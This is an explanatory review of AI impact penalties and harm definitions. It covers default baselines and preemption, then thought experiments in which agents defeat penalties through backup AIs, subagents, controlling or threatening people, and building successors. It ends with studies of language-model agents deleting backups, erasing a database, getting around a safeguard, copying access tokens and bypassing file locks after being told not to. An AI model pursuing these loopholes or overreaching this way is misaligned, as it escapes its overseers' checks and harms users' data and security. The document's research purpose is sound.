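The same treatment can be harmless or harmful depending on the default. The next table shows the expected harm of each choice under three defaults, calculated from Richens and colleagues' model of the two treatments.

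| Choice | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 causes harm and treatment 2 does not. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking the question. They would set the default to no treatment when judging a passing stranger who does not treat a patient, so the stranger causes no harm. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, they would set the default to treatment 1, so failing to treat the patient causes harm.

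In the driving example, if the default is to let go of the wheel, knocking down the wall counts as harmless under the formula because the crash would have been worse. The formula needs a safe default as much as the impact penalty did.

Using the current standard of care as the default can also lead a hospital to adopt a treatment that leaves most patients worse off than no treatment would. In Sawant and Stensrud's invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that changed its standard whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones.

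Their example counts how many people lose, not how much. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar count, the proportion of people an action harms, for sequences of decisions. Richens and colleagues' penalised utility never leads back to an earlier default, because the current default counts as harmless and any replacement must therefore have a higher expected utility. Sawant and Stensrud would compare expected utilities alone, which also gives a consistent ranking but cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

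### Preemption and omission

Richens and colleagues' formula is based on a philosophical account in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. One objection to this account is *preemption*, where another cause would have done the same damage. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Alice has still harmed him. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

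Impact penalties have the same weakness. With an inaction baseline, an agent could smash a vase without penalty at the moment the vase would have fallen off a conveyor belt. Two agents that back each other up could also each cause damage without penalty, because the other would have caused it anyway.

The appendices to *Counterfactual harm* deal with preemption by following only some of an action's effects. Alice's theft of Bob's clubs prevented Eve from stealing them. The comparison removes Alice's theft but still assumes that Eve does not steal. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

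The causal model does not determine which effects to leave out, so someone has to decide. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to keep Eve from torturing him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues ignore the effect on Eve in the first and include it in the second, because Alice shot Bob in order to prevent the torture.

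The other objection concerns omissions. If Alice considers giving Bob some golf clubs but decides to keep them, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here is to give him nothing. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him.

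### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility is below the default.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something worse.

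Their test for causation can hold some facts fixed while changing the event, which handles preemption much as ignoring the effect on Eve does. The default utility handles omission. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a country where people do not usually tip.

In their driving example, a car heading for a stationary vehicle cannot wait for its driver, Bob, to act, so it hits the safety fence and injures him. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob, because hitting the fence caused his injury. But if the car's only alternative was to do nothing, the harm was not strict, since he would have been hurt more badly. Bob claims that he could have steered to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and an alert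 counts as an option, the harm was strict. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which actions count as options.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers measure the size of a harm by subtracting the person's actual utility from the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. The fence therefore causes a harm of 0.5.

One objection to Richens and colleagues' formula is that it can never find harm in the default action. For example, if the default is to follow treatment guidelines, the formula would miss the harm to a patient who has a rare allergic reaction to the recommended drug. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that comparing the drug with no treatment would reveal the harm.

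They in turn object that Beckers and colleagues find harm where there was none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Beckers and colleagues' test can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and a rescue would then have saved the soldier. The officer therefore counts as having harmed him, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer decided.

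With a default utility, designers of a driving agent do not need to find a manoeuvre that is always safe. They can set the default at "nobody is hurt", so that letting go of the wheel counts as harm whenever another available action would have caused less injury. But the agent has to search through the alternatives and the facts it might hold fixed, which Richens and colleagues consider impractical when there are many variables or a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. Beckers and colleagues expect to use small models with few variables, so their definition is better suited to deciding who harmed Bob after the crash than to steering the car.

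## How a capable agent can keep the measured difference small and still overreach

An agent can lower its impact penalty by doing less, or by finding a plan whose effects the formula doesn't measure. Agents in gridworlds can rarely find such a plan, because they cannot program machines, persuade people or predict what another AI will do. This section is about agents that can do these things. Its arguments come from thought experiments and small worked examples, and they show which plans a penalty would favour, not what a trained system would do.

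### Two agents that back each other up

Armstrong noticed that two AIs with the same task can each have a small measured impact because the other would probably do the job anyway. Suppose that if either does nothing, there is a 99% chance that the other will do the whole job. By acting, each AI raises the probability of the result from 0.99 to 1, so each is credited with about 1% of the effect. Those shares add up to 2%, although there would have been no effect without the two AIs.

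The earlier stock market example shows how this changes an AI's choice. Without a backup AI, the modest plan had an R of 0.003 and the market takeover had an R of 0.19. Now suppose that if the AI fails to start, there is a 99% chance that its owners switch on a second AI. The table shows R for each plan, depending on what the second AI would do.

| First AI's plan | Second AI would follow the modest plan | Second AI would take over the market |
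|---|---|---|
| Modest plan | 0.00003 | 0.185 |
| Market takeover | 0.187 | 0.0019 |

If the second AI would otherwise take over the market, the first AI's takeover counts as low impact, while its modest plan counts as disruptive. The second AI can reason the same way about the first. A commenter on Armstrong's work described the worst case, in which every AI decides to destroy the world because the next one would have destroyed it anyway.

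The argument assumes that the baseline contains the other AI and that the two would behave alike. Both assumptions are plausible if the owners have several copies of one system. The best reply is to compare with a world in which neither AI was turned on, which brings the takeover's R back to 0.19. Armstrong would do this by making each AI indifferent to the other, as in the laser plan.

An agent might also build its own backup. Yudkowsky describes an AI that builds a second AI during its first task. The two then take the same steps the first would have taken alone, so the second adds little to the measured difference. By the next task, each AI has a backup. Designers could require the first AI to consider how the backup will affect its later tasks. But an AI that tries to lower its impact across several tasks has a reason to steer its programmers towards tasks with low penalties.

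### Small effects that add up

Armstrong and Levinstein propose the same indifference for a long series of AIs whose separate decisions add up to a large change. This helps prevent harmful joint plans, because an AI that assumes the others are off expects nobody to do the rest and so has no reason to do its share. It works less well when small independent effects add up. If 1,000 AIs run factories along a river and each takes a thousandth of the water, the river runs dry, yet each AI calculates that it removes only 0.1% of the flow, whether it assumes the others are on or off.

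A penalty on the combined effect of all 1,000 AIs would count the dry river, but someone would have to decide which AIs belong to the group, and each AI would have to predict what the others will do.

*High impact from low impact continued* points out that indifference also permits the laser plan's robot, which behaves well only if the other AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that people stop patching a design when they run out of objections to it, which may happen before the design is safe.

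The news that a reduced-impact AI had succeeded might change society, and the AI's penalty would include that change. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considered having people commit to a million such experiments, so that any one result would matter less. This may help when the experiments are harmless. But if they all do the same kind of damage, each one is compared with a world that the others have already damaged.

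### A second agent outside the penalty

A stepwise penalty is always zero for a no-op. Armstrong explains in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that an agent can exploit this by building a *subagent*, a second agent that pursues the same goal, and then doing nothing forever. Unless the penalty includes inaction rollouts, the subagent's actions add nothing to it.

The first agent still has to build the subagent without incurring a large penalty. The *Appendix* to Armstrong's series of posts on subagents gives an example using AUP. A robot earns a reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a corridor. Teleporters line the corridor, and a robot that enters one can travel anywhere from then on. The designers want to keep the robot from gaining this power, so they make standing on an isolated red button the auxiliary goal, because only a robot that can teleport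 can reach it.

The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, so it could reach the red button in three turns. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value for that goal is 0.9³, or 0.729.

| Event | First robot's value for the red button | Penalty | Can any robot teleport? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot waits at the start | 0.729 | 0 | No |
| First robot steps towards a teleporter | 0.81 | 0.081 | No |
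| First robot stays where it is and builds a second robot | 0.729 | 0 | No |
| First robot idles while the second enters a teleporter | 0.729 | 0 | Yes |

If the penalty is weighted heavily enough and there are no spare parts nearby, the robot zigzags down the corridor as the designers wanted, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. If there are spare parts nearby, it can instead build a second robot that enters a teleporter and travels straight to the blue button. The first robot never gets closer to the red button, so it incurs no penalty. This plan is worth choosing if building the second robot takes sufficiently less time than walking.

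Switching to the inaction baseline does not help in this example if the penalty still measures the first robot's abilities, because that robot's value for the red button is 0.729 in the baseline too. If the penalty instead measures facts about the world, such as where the spare parts are, it includes the effect of building the second robot for as long as that robot exists, no matter which robot is acting, because the parts are still lying in a heap in the baseline.

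Armstrong calls a penalty *indexical* if it refers to a particular agent, as the word "I" refers to a particular speaker. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) combines his results, which the next table summarises.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | A subagent can defeat it | Still applies |
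| Losses in the first agent's abilities | A subagent can defeat it | Still applies |
| Gains in the first agent's abilities | A subagent can defeat it | A subagent can mostly defeat it |

The last two rows differ because a subagent can easily act on the first agent's behalf without making the first agent more capable, but cannot so easily make up for abilities the first agent has given away. If the first robot had to give its own legs to the second, it could no longer reach the red button, and a penalty on losses would apply. A subagent therefore weakens AUP's penalty on gains, which is meant to limit an agent's power.

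### Would rollouts catch the subagent?

A commenter objected that an inaction rollout would simulate what the second robot does after the first switches it on. If the second robot achieves any of the auxiliary goals in that simulation, the first receives a penalty for creating it. The commenter suggested an auxiliary goal of reaching any state other than the one before the second robot existed. An idle robot would not achieve this goal by itself, but a second robot would achieve it by moving.

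Armstrong replied that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is created. A rule against gaining the *ability* to press the red button then becomes a rule against pressing it, so the subagent can learn to teleport as long as it doesn't press the button. Creating the subagent may incur a penalty, but the agent will still create it if every other useful plan incurs a larger one. The commenter agreed that this could make a subagent attractive, because the agent would avoid the repeated penalties that rollouts impose for steering round each bend in a winding road.

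The first robot also controls how the second is programmed. AUP calculates how well the first robot would do if it started pursuing the red button. The first robot can tell the second to stay out of its way in that case, and otherwise to do whatever earns the most reward within certain limits. This keeps the first robot's calculated value constant. In practice, the second robot never has to stay out of the way, because the first never pursues the red button.

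The plan requires an agent that understands its own penalty and can write a reliable program for another machine. Designers could try to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but they would need a way to recognise a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot programmed to roll straight past the red button with a boulder rolling along the same path. The robot's program stops it from turning towards the button, and the boulder's momentum stops the boulder. It is hard to say why the penalty should count what the robot could have done but not what the boulder could have done.

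Another commenter considered deleting the no-op term from AUP's formula, so that the agent would lose points whenever an auxiliary goal became easier to achieve. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at those goals, because the formula does not distinguish people from subagents. The commenter concluded that a robust measure would need to include details of the specific environment. Turner disagreed because simple measures had already worked in complex environments. Turner and colleagues' results in SafeLife support him on ordinary side effects, but they don't test the subagent problem, because an agent that creates and removes cells in a game has no practical way to build and program a subagent. Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge for impact measures.

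### Holding the world still

An agent can also match the baseline by controlling whatever would otherwise depart from it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that edits its programmers' minds so that they do exactly what they would have done if the AI had done nothing. Another AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. A third uses its first task to set up a weather-control system so that its later actions don't disturb the weather.

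Suppose an AI installs a water pump in a village, and the villagers' reactions add 5 to its penalty. If the AI could use equipment that added only 1 to the penalty to make them behave as they would have without the pump, it would prefer to control them at any penalty weight, as long as doing so did not interfere with its task.

This argument assumes that the AI can easily control people and that the penalty compares what people do rather than what they are free to do. Counting only foreseeable effects, as Armstrong proposed, removes much of the incentive to control the weather but not the incentive to control the villagers, because anyone can foresee that they will use a new pump.

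Immobilising or controlling people is itself a very large effect, but the measure has to register it. A penalty on changes in the villagers' behaviour would miss it, because controlled villagers behave just as they do in the baseline. A penalty on changes in what the villagers could still do would register it, but AUP measures what the *agent* could do. Turner said he did not know how to penalise the agent for stopping people from having effects without giving it a strong incentive to offset.

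An unbounded penalty may give the agent another reason to seek control. A one-in-a-billion chance that a plan will lead to an R of a trillion adds 1,000 to the expected penalty. The agent would take extreme precautions against an event that will almost certainly never happen, much as the broom kept guarding against a leak in the cauldron. Yudkowsky's answer is that the penalty for increasingly unlikely disasters must not grow faster than their probability falls.

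### Preventing people's reactions, or working through them

Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it stops people from having effects as well as limiting its own. In his example, a machine pushes a vase to one side, within reach of a person who then decides to break it. If the baseline is a world in which the machine did nothing, the machine's penalty includes the breakage, because the vase is whole in that world. The machine can avoid that penalty by keeping people away from vases.

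Turner compared the agent's plan with inaction one step at a time and left out whatever people chose to do in response. This removes the agent's reason to restrain people, but it lets the agent avoid a penalty by getting people to do the damage.

Suppose a robot has to clear a vase off a shelf while a visitor is in the room. The numbers for expected damage in the table are invented.

| Plan | Damage done by the visitor | Robot's direct effects | Penalty if reactions count | Penalty if reactions are exempt |
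|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the vase to a low table | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Move the vase and lock the visitor out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threaten the visitor until she smashes the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the visitor's reactions count toward the measured difference, the robot does best by locking her out. If they are exempt, threatening her is penalized no more than moving the vase, so the robot will threaten her if that is slightly quicker.

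Turner's analysis assumes that the machine can predict people perfectly and identify every agent around it. Neither assumption creates the dilemma, and weakening them would probably make it harder to separate the machine's effects from other people's. A commenter on his proposal thought that penalizing an agent for people's reactions might instead teach it to avoid undue influence. The commenter also thought that some combination of the two baselines might work better, since the stepwise baseline discourages offsetting but allows manipulation, while the inaction baseline discourages manipulation but allows offsetting.

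Nobody in the exchange had a way to tell a threat from an innocent action without judging what kinds of influence are acceptable. Turner became more pessimistic about finding one. He guessed that a solution might resemble the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among the participants by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join.

The Shapley value helps with the backup problem. If either of two AIs could do the whole job, the first to join adds everything and the second adds nothing, so averaged over both orders, each is responsible for half. Their shares add up to the full effect instead of 2%. In the vase example, the robot and the visitor are each half responsible for the broken vase, because it breaks only if both act as they did. But the split is the same whether the robot moved the vase or threatened the visitor, so the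 simplest version of the method does not make the distinction Turner needed.

### Changing what the no-op would lead to

An agent's earlier actions partly determine what a no-op would lead to now. Turner credits Armstrong with the argument that an agent could exploit this by building a successor that makes the agent safe and powerful if the agent takes a no-op. The measured difference between seizing power and doing nothing would then be small.

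Suppose the agent's attainable value for an auxiliary goal is 2 after a no-op and 9 after it seizes a power station, so seizing the station has a penalty of 7. If a successor would give it the station anyway, the value after a no-op is also 9 and the penalty is zero.

Building the successor raises the agent's attainable value from 2 to 9, so the penalty of 7 should apply at that point if the measure registers the change and looks far enough ahead. The agent can still gain if it hides the change, as the first robot hid its subagent's power, or if one penalty of 7 replaces many later ones. An inaction baseline that starts before the agent's first action would prevent this, because nobody builds a successor in that baseline world, but the designers would then have to accept the offsetting that this baseline encourages.

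Some versions of AUP divide the penalty by the agent's attainable value after a no-op, which also gives the agent an incentive to raise that value before making other changes. If the value rises from 2 to 9, the scaled penalty for a later change of 0.5 falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, even though the change itself is no smaller.

A commenter on Turner's work described a more speculative version, in which an AI takes over the world and creates many simulations of itself. In each simulation, a no-op has the same consequences as an attempted takeover, so the takeover counts as low-impact. An AI planning this might conclude that it is probably already in a simulation, and that carrying out the plan would therefore have almost no impact. Turner replied that this requires an unusual way of making decisions. His penalties are reward functions for a reinforcement learning agent, and he saw no reason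 why training on them would make an agent think this way. The commenter at first accepted this, then worried that an AI might reach the same conclusion while trying to work out which world its reward came from.

### Do impact penalties address the main risks?

These loopholes matter less if impact penalties would not have prevented the worst outcomes anyway. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's work but wrote that research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. He based the recommendation partly on Turner's general approach to research and on the judgement of other researchers who were more excited about the topic.

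Turner begins his defence by admitting that the core problem is unsolved. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), asks whether people could still build intelligent agents that have limited impact and do not seek power. He conjectures that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give an agent reasons to gain power. If so, removing those reasons would protect people's ability to get what they want, even if the agent knew nothing about their values.

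To limit power without the loopholes in random auxiliary goals, Turner proposed penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its *own* goal. The subagent trick seems harder here, because the ability the penalty measures is the one the agent wants to use. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the idea was coherent, because pursuing a goal over time usually involves becoming better able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paper clips this month without expanding production. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to better steel. Turner thought these were good questions but still believed there was a useful idea behind the example.

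Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking is the main route to catastrophe. She imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. Turner's newer penalty would discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic. She also noted that he had tested it only in a gridworld with an off-switch. Turner answered that he was concerned with superintelligent systems, which might avoid obvious damage while people still had power over them. He thought it made sense to address power-seeking first for such systems. But the escape in Krakovna's example is accidental, so an AI that was trying to avoid obvious damage might still cause it.

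Paul Christiano raised a different objection. He expects the most likely disaster to be gradual, with AI systems making the world change faster and people losing the ability to understand and steer events. People would rely on AI to help them cope, so they would want it to have large effects. Low impact would be most useful if everyone had the technology to transform the world quickly but had agreed not to, and worried about doing so by accident. Christiano thought this situation unlikely. Turner lists competition among his own reasons for pessimism. A penalty takes time and computing power, and one developer who weakens or removes it could undo everyone else's restraint.

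Some critics would rather teach an AI which changes people object to than define impact. One argued that if an AI can learn what a "big change" is, it can use that concept without a formula. If 1% of big changes matter to people, it could start by giving every big change a 1% chance of mattering, then ask or hold back accordingly. Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten checkers who each make 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can cover 440 items, so a catastrophic action ranked 1,000th would go ahead unchecked. He hoped that an explicit definition of low impact would also help designers understand what a trained system had learned to avoid, particularly when it gained new options.

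Turner has since added a warning to one of his early posts that treating a reward function as an agent's goal is a serious misconception. In his later view, reward during training shapes the computations an AI learns, and the AI need not end up with reward as its goal. An AI trained with an impact penalty might therefore never look for the loopholes described here, but it also might not stay cautious in situations unlike its training. The loopholes apply most directly to the kind of agent Armstrong described, which calculates the penalty for each plan and chooses the plan with the best score.

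## Do-nothing comparisons for language-model agents

In a *language-model agent*, a model trained to produce text also chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The agent does not normally calculate a penalty for each plan, so designers who want a do-nothing comparison have to add it themselves. They must decide which output counts as a no-op and find a way to predict what would follow from it.

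### Stopping, asking or handing the task back

A language-model agent often lacks the short list of moves, including a no-op, that a gridworld agent chooses from. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that a language-model agent's actions are often only implicit in the text it writes, and that the same words can mean different things in different situations. Even silence can have large effects. If a user writes "I'll delete everything at five unless you object", an empty reply lets the deletion go ahead.

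Steps also vary in how much they do. One command may delete a single file, while another starts a script that deletes files for an hour. If the agent takes a no-op after starting the script, the script keeps deleting files. Stopping halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old files from a shared folder. The folder holds 20 temporary files that nobody needs and an old backup with the only copy of a colleague's passwords. The agent could stop without replying, ask the user which files she means, or hand the task back to her.

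If the agent asks, the user will approve deleting the temporary files. A careful user has a 10% chance of also approving deletion of the backup, and a hurried one has a 90% chance. If the agent hands the task back, the user has a 50% chance of deleting the temporary files herself, and otherwise nobody deletes anything. The table gives the total penalty with each option as the baseline. The penalty for each file is the difference between its probability of deletion under the plan and under the baseline.

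| Agent's plan | Baseline: stop | Baseline: ask a careful user | Baseline: ask a hurried user | Baseline: hand back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 10 |
| Delete the temporary files | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Delete everything | 21 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11 |

When the baseline is to stop, most of the penalty comes from the work the user requested. Losing the passwords adds only 1 point, because this measure counts every file equally. If the user's reaction counts as an effect of the agent's message, asking a careful user has a penalty of 20.1, slightly more than deleting the temporary files without asking, so the agent has a reason not to ask.

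When the baseline is to ask the user, the agent relies on its prediction of her answer. If it expects a hurried user to approve everything, it receives almost no penalty for deleting everything without asking her. This baseline can therefore allow a deletion that asking might have prevented, even though it sounds like the most cautious option.

Handing the task back is close to a goal-met baseline, because the user may then do the job herself. If the comparison included only cases where she does, deleting the temporary files would have a penalty of 0 and deleting everything a penalty of 1. But the agent would have to predict which files she would delete, and if it could do that reliably, it would hardly need the penalty.

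Asking the user works better as an action than as a baseline. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar request to tidy a folder, which contained two pieces of trash, two project files and a backup holding the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the backup.

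Across about 7,500 runs, agents in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, took out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Agents in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which have more permissive defaults, did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework. The frameworks may differ in other ways, so asking before continuing may not account for the whole gap.

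Claude Code overreached in none of the runs that included an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, compared with 17.1% of the matching runs without one. However, writing such a statement for every request brings back the problem of listing in advance what an agent must leave alone.

Qu and colleagues also count reading certain sensitive files, such as saved keys, as overreach. Reading changes nothing in the folder, so comparing its contents with what they would be after a no-op would not detect it. A penalty like AUP's could apply if the keys let the agent log in to more systems.

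### Inferring the hidden facts

An inaction baseline for a long session requires the agent to reason about the past as well as the future. If a file has disappeared since the morning, the agent must work out whether a colleague or its own script deleted it, because only the colleague's deletion would also have happened if the agent had done nothing.

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference with short computer programs and arithmetic problems that contain a hidden value. In one problem, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to work out what 11 trays would have cost.

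The discounted price of six trays is $350.88, so the fees come to $3, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. The solver has to infer the fee from what happened, change the number of trays and calculate the new total. The matching interventional problem includes the fee, so the solver doesn't have to infer it.

GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the interventional problems and 68.6% of the counterfactual ones. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95.1% and 82.2%, respectively. In the programming version, the model receives a program's code, one input and the output, but not the hidden value. It must list every output that a different input could have produced with the same hidden value. The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions for which each of three models listed exactly the right outputs.

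| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the programs once they had the hidden value. Vashishtha and colleagues reported a drop of 25–40% from interventional to counterfactual questions for o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. The drop varied: o4-mini scored 90.2% on longer branches, so its drop there was less than 10 points.

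Models often failed when inferring the hidden value. Some tried every possibility, and others assumed a number. Reinforcement learning on programs with simple branches raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.9% to 67.8% on new programs of that type, but only from 3.3% to 8.1% on programs with loops, which were not part of that training.

### Do newer models reason better about alternatives?

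Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have made the models look weaker than they are.

CounterBench may not be a good test of reasoning either. A simple classifier trained on a different benchmark scored 79.1% on it using only superficial features of the wording. Vashishtha and colleagues also object that CounterBench supplies all the relevant facts, so a solver has no hidden value to infer.

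Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLADDER, an older benchmark. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background and causal structure that a solver should need, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed the probabilities required for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The models had probably learned patterns from published CLADDER questions. Neither benchmark shows whether newer models have closed the gap that Vashishtha and colleagues found.

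Open-ended questions are closer to what an agent would face in an office. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%. Nobody knows the true answers, so the scores measure how well a model explained its causal reasoning, and a convincing explanation could still be a poor prediction.

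Predicting the effects of an action is harder when other people are also acting. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used language models to predict the results of moves in Diplomacy, a strategy game with several players. The models' predictions were inaccurate for actions that nobody had taken, although fine-tuned models did much better when given the other players' actions. When an agent used a model to choose among more candidate moves, the predicted benefit of its choice increased but the actual benefit did not.

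An agent that chooses the plan with the lowest predicted penalty could make the same mistake, because the plan that looks safest among many may be the one whose damage the model has underestimated most. The shared folder also presents this difficulty, because its other users will react to whatever the agent deletes.

### Carrying the facts into the baseline

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat in a current. A world model can learn from records of past trips where boats usually end up on each heading. But those records cannot show where one particular boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current, unless the designers add assumptions.

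Over a short time, however, changing the heading makes nearly the same difference whatever the current. The model can therefore start from the boat's actual position and add the difference it predicts between the two headings. If the current carried the boat two metres further east than expected, the estimate for the other heading includes those two metres. The approximation gets worse over longer periods, so it works better for comparing actions over one short step than for estimating a whole day of inaction. It also works better for boats than for shared folders, where a single deletion can change what everyone does next.

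A second approach is to infer the hidden conditions and rerun the events. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile-phone network at an operator's request. Afterwards, the operator may want to know what would have happened with a different request. The system keeps the random draws the language model used to choose its words. It estimates the network's hidden conditions from the observed results, then runs a simulator with the new request under those conditions.

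Farzaneh and colleagues could check the estimates because their "real" network was itself an emulation, which they could rerun with the same random seed. The method used a simplified simulator with the right hidden conditions, and its average error in data speed was 0.15. The error was 0.28 for a fresh run on the more realistic emulated network, which ignored what had happened the first time and so had new hidden conditions. An AI judge found the method's report closest to the true alternative in 92 of 100 cases.

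Krakovna asked what could replace shared random numbers outside a simulation, and estimating them from events, as this method does, may be an answer. Replacing the alternative request with a no-op would give an inaction baseline. But the method needs a good simulator, and nobody has one for the people who share an office folder. Farzaneh and colleagues can also produce a set of reports that very probably includes a good one, but calibrating this set requires examples for which the true alternative is known. They tested one emulated network with Llama 3 8B and left longer conversations and groups of agents for future work.

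Pona and colleagues instead estimate what the *agent* would have done in another situation. In their example, an agent playing a text adventure chooses option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Carrying over the number 2 would predict reckless behaviour, so their method carries over a description of the choice, such as "cautious", and makes cautious options in the new scene more likely.

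They also altered GPT-2 XL so that it would write biographies of women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method, compared with 40% when they carried over the model's choices of individual words. The method requires many samples, and someone must choose a description that captures what matters. The tests used small models. A do-nothing baseline already specifies the agent's action, so this method does not help predict how the world would respond, but it could help predict what *other* language-model agents in the shared folder would have done.

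Overman and Bayati adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents. They report that the rates of unwanted outcomes closely matched the limits they set in advance.

### What a comparison would have needed to know

Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased PocketOS's production database and its backup. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes two more cases from the developers' own reports. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around a safeguard that blocked certain commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens, which work like passwords, to a remote machine so that it could restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job running.

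A comparison with a no-op could have flagged the command that erased the database, because the database would have survived if the agent had done nothing. But the agent's world model would have had to predict that the command would erase both the live data and the backup. An agent that mistook the database for a disposable copy would have predicted almost no harm.

The copied tokens are harder to flag. If the agent had done nothing, the job would have stayed stalled, so the most visible difference is the restarted job, which the user may have welcomed. The comparison would also have to include who could now use the tokens. To flag the safeguard case, the agent would have to know that someone had blocked the commands on purpose. If an authorised person would have produced the same code, comparing the code alone would reveal no problem.

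Lim and Neo tested similar situations with Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through. Another model then continued each session by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. In one situation, the user only asked questions. In another, the agent's own login failed, but a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. In the third, a file the agent needed to edit was locked.

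Average overreach across the 900 tests was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, but it depended heavily on the situation. Agents used the colleague's login in only 1% to 6% of tests. Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. It also kept getting around file locks after being explicitly told not to, whereas the other two models stopped.

A stop baseline would work well when the user only asks questions, since the user hasn't requested any change to the code. When the agent used the colleague's login, the uploaded code might have been identical to what the user wanted, so the comparison would have to include whose name was on it. Neither Lim and Neo nor Qu and colleagues gave the agents an impact penalty. Their results therefore show how often agents overreach without one, but not whether a do-nothing comparison would restrain the same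 models.

In one test, Kimi K3 wrote that a file lock might be part of a test. A scan of the 900 continuations found possible suspicion of a test in 5, and no model stated outright that it was in one. The scan would miss any suspicion that a model did not express.

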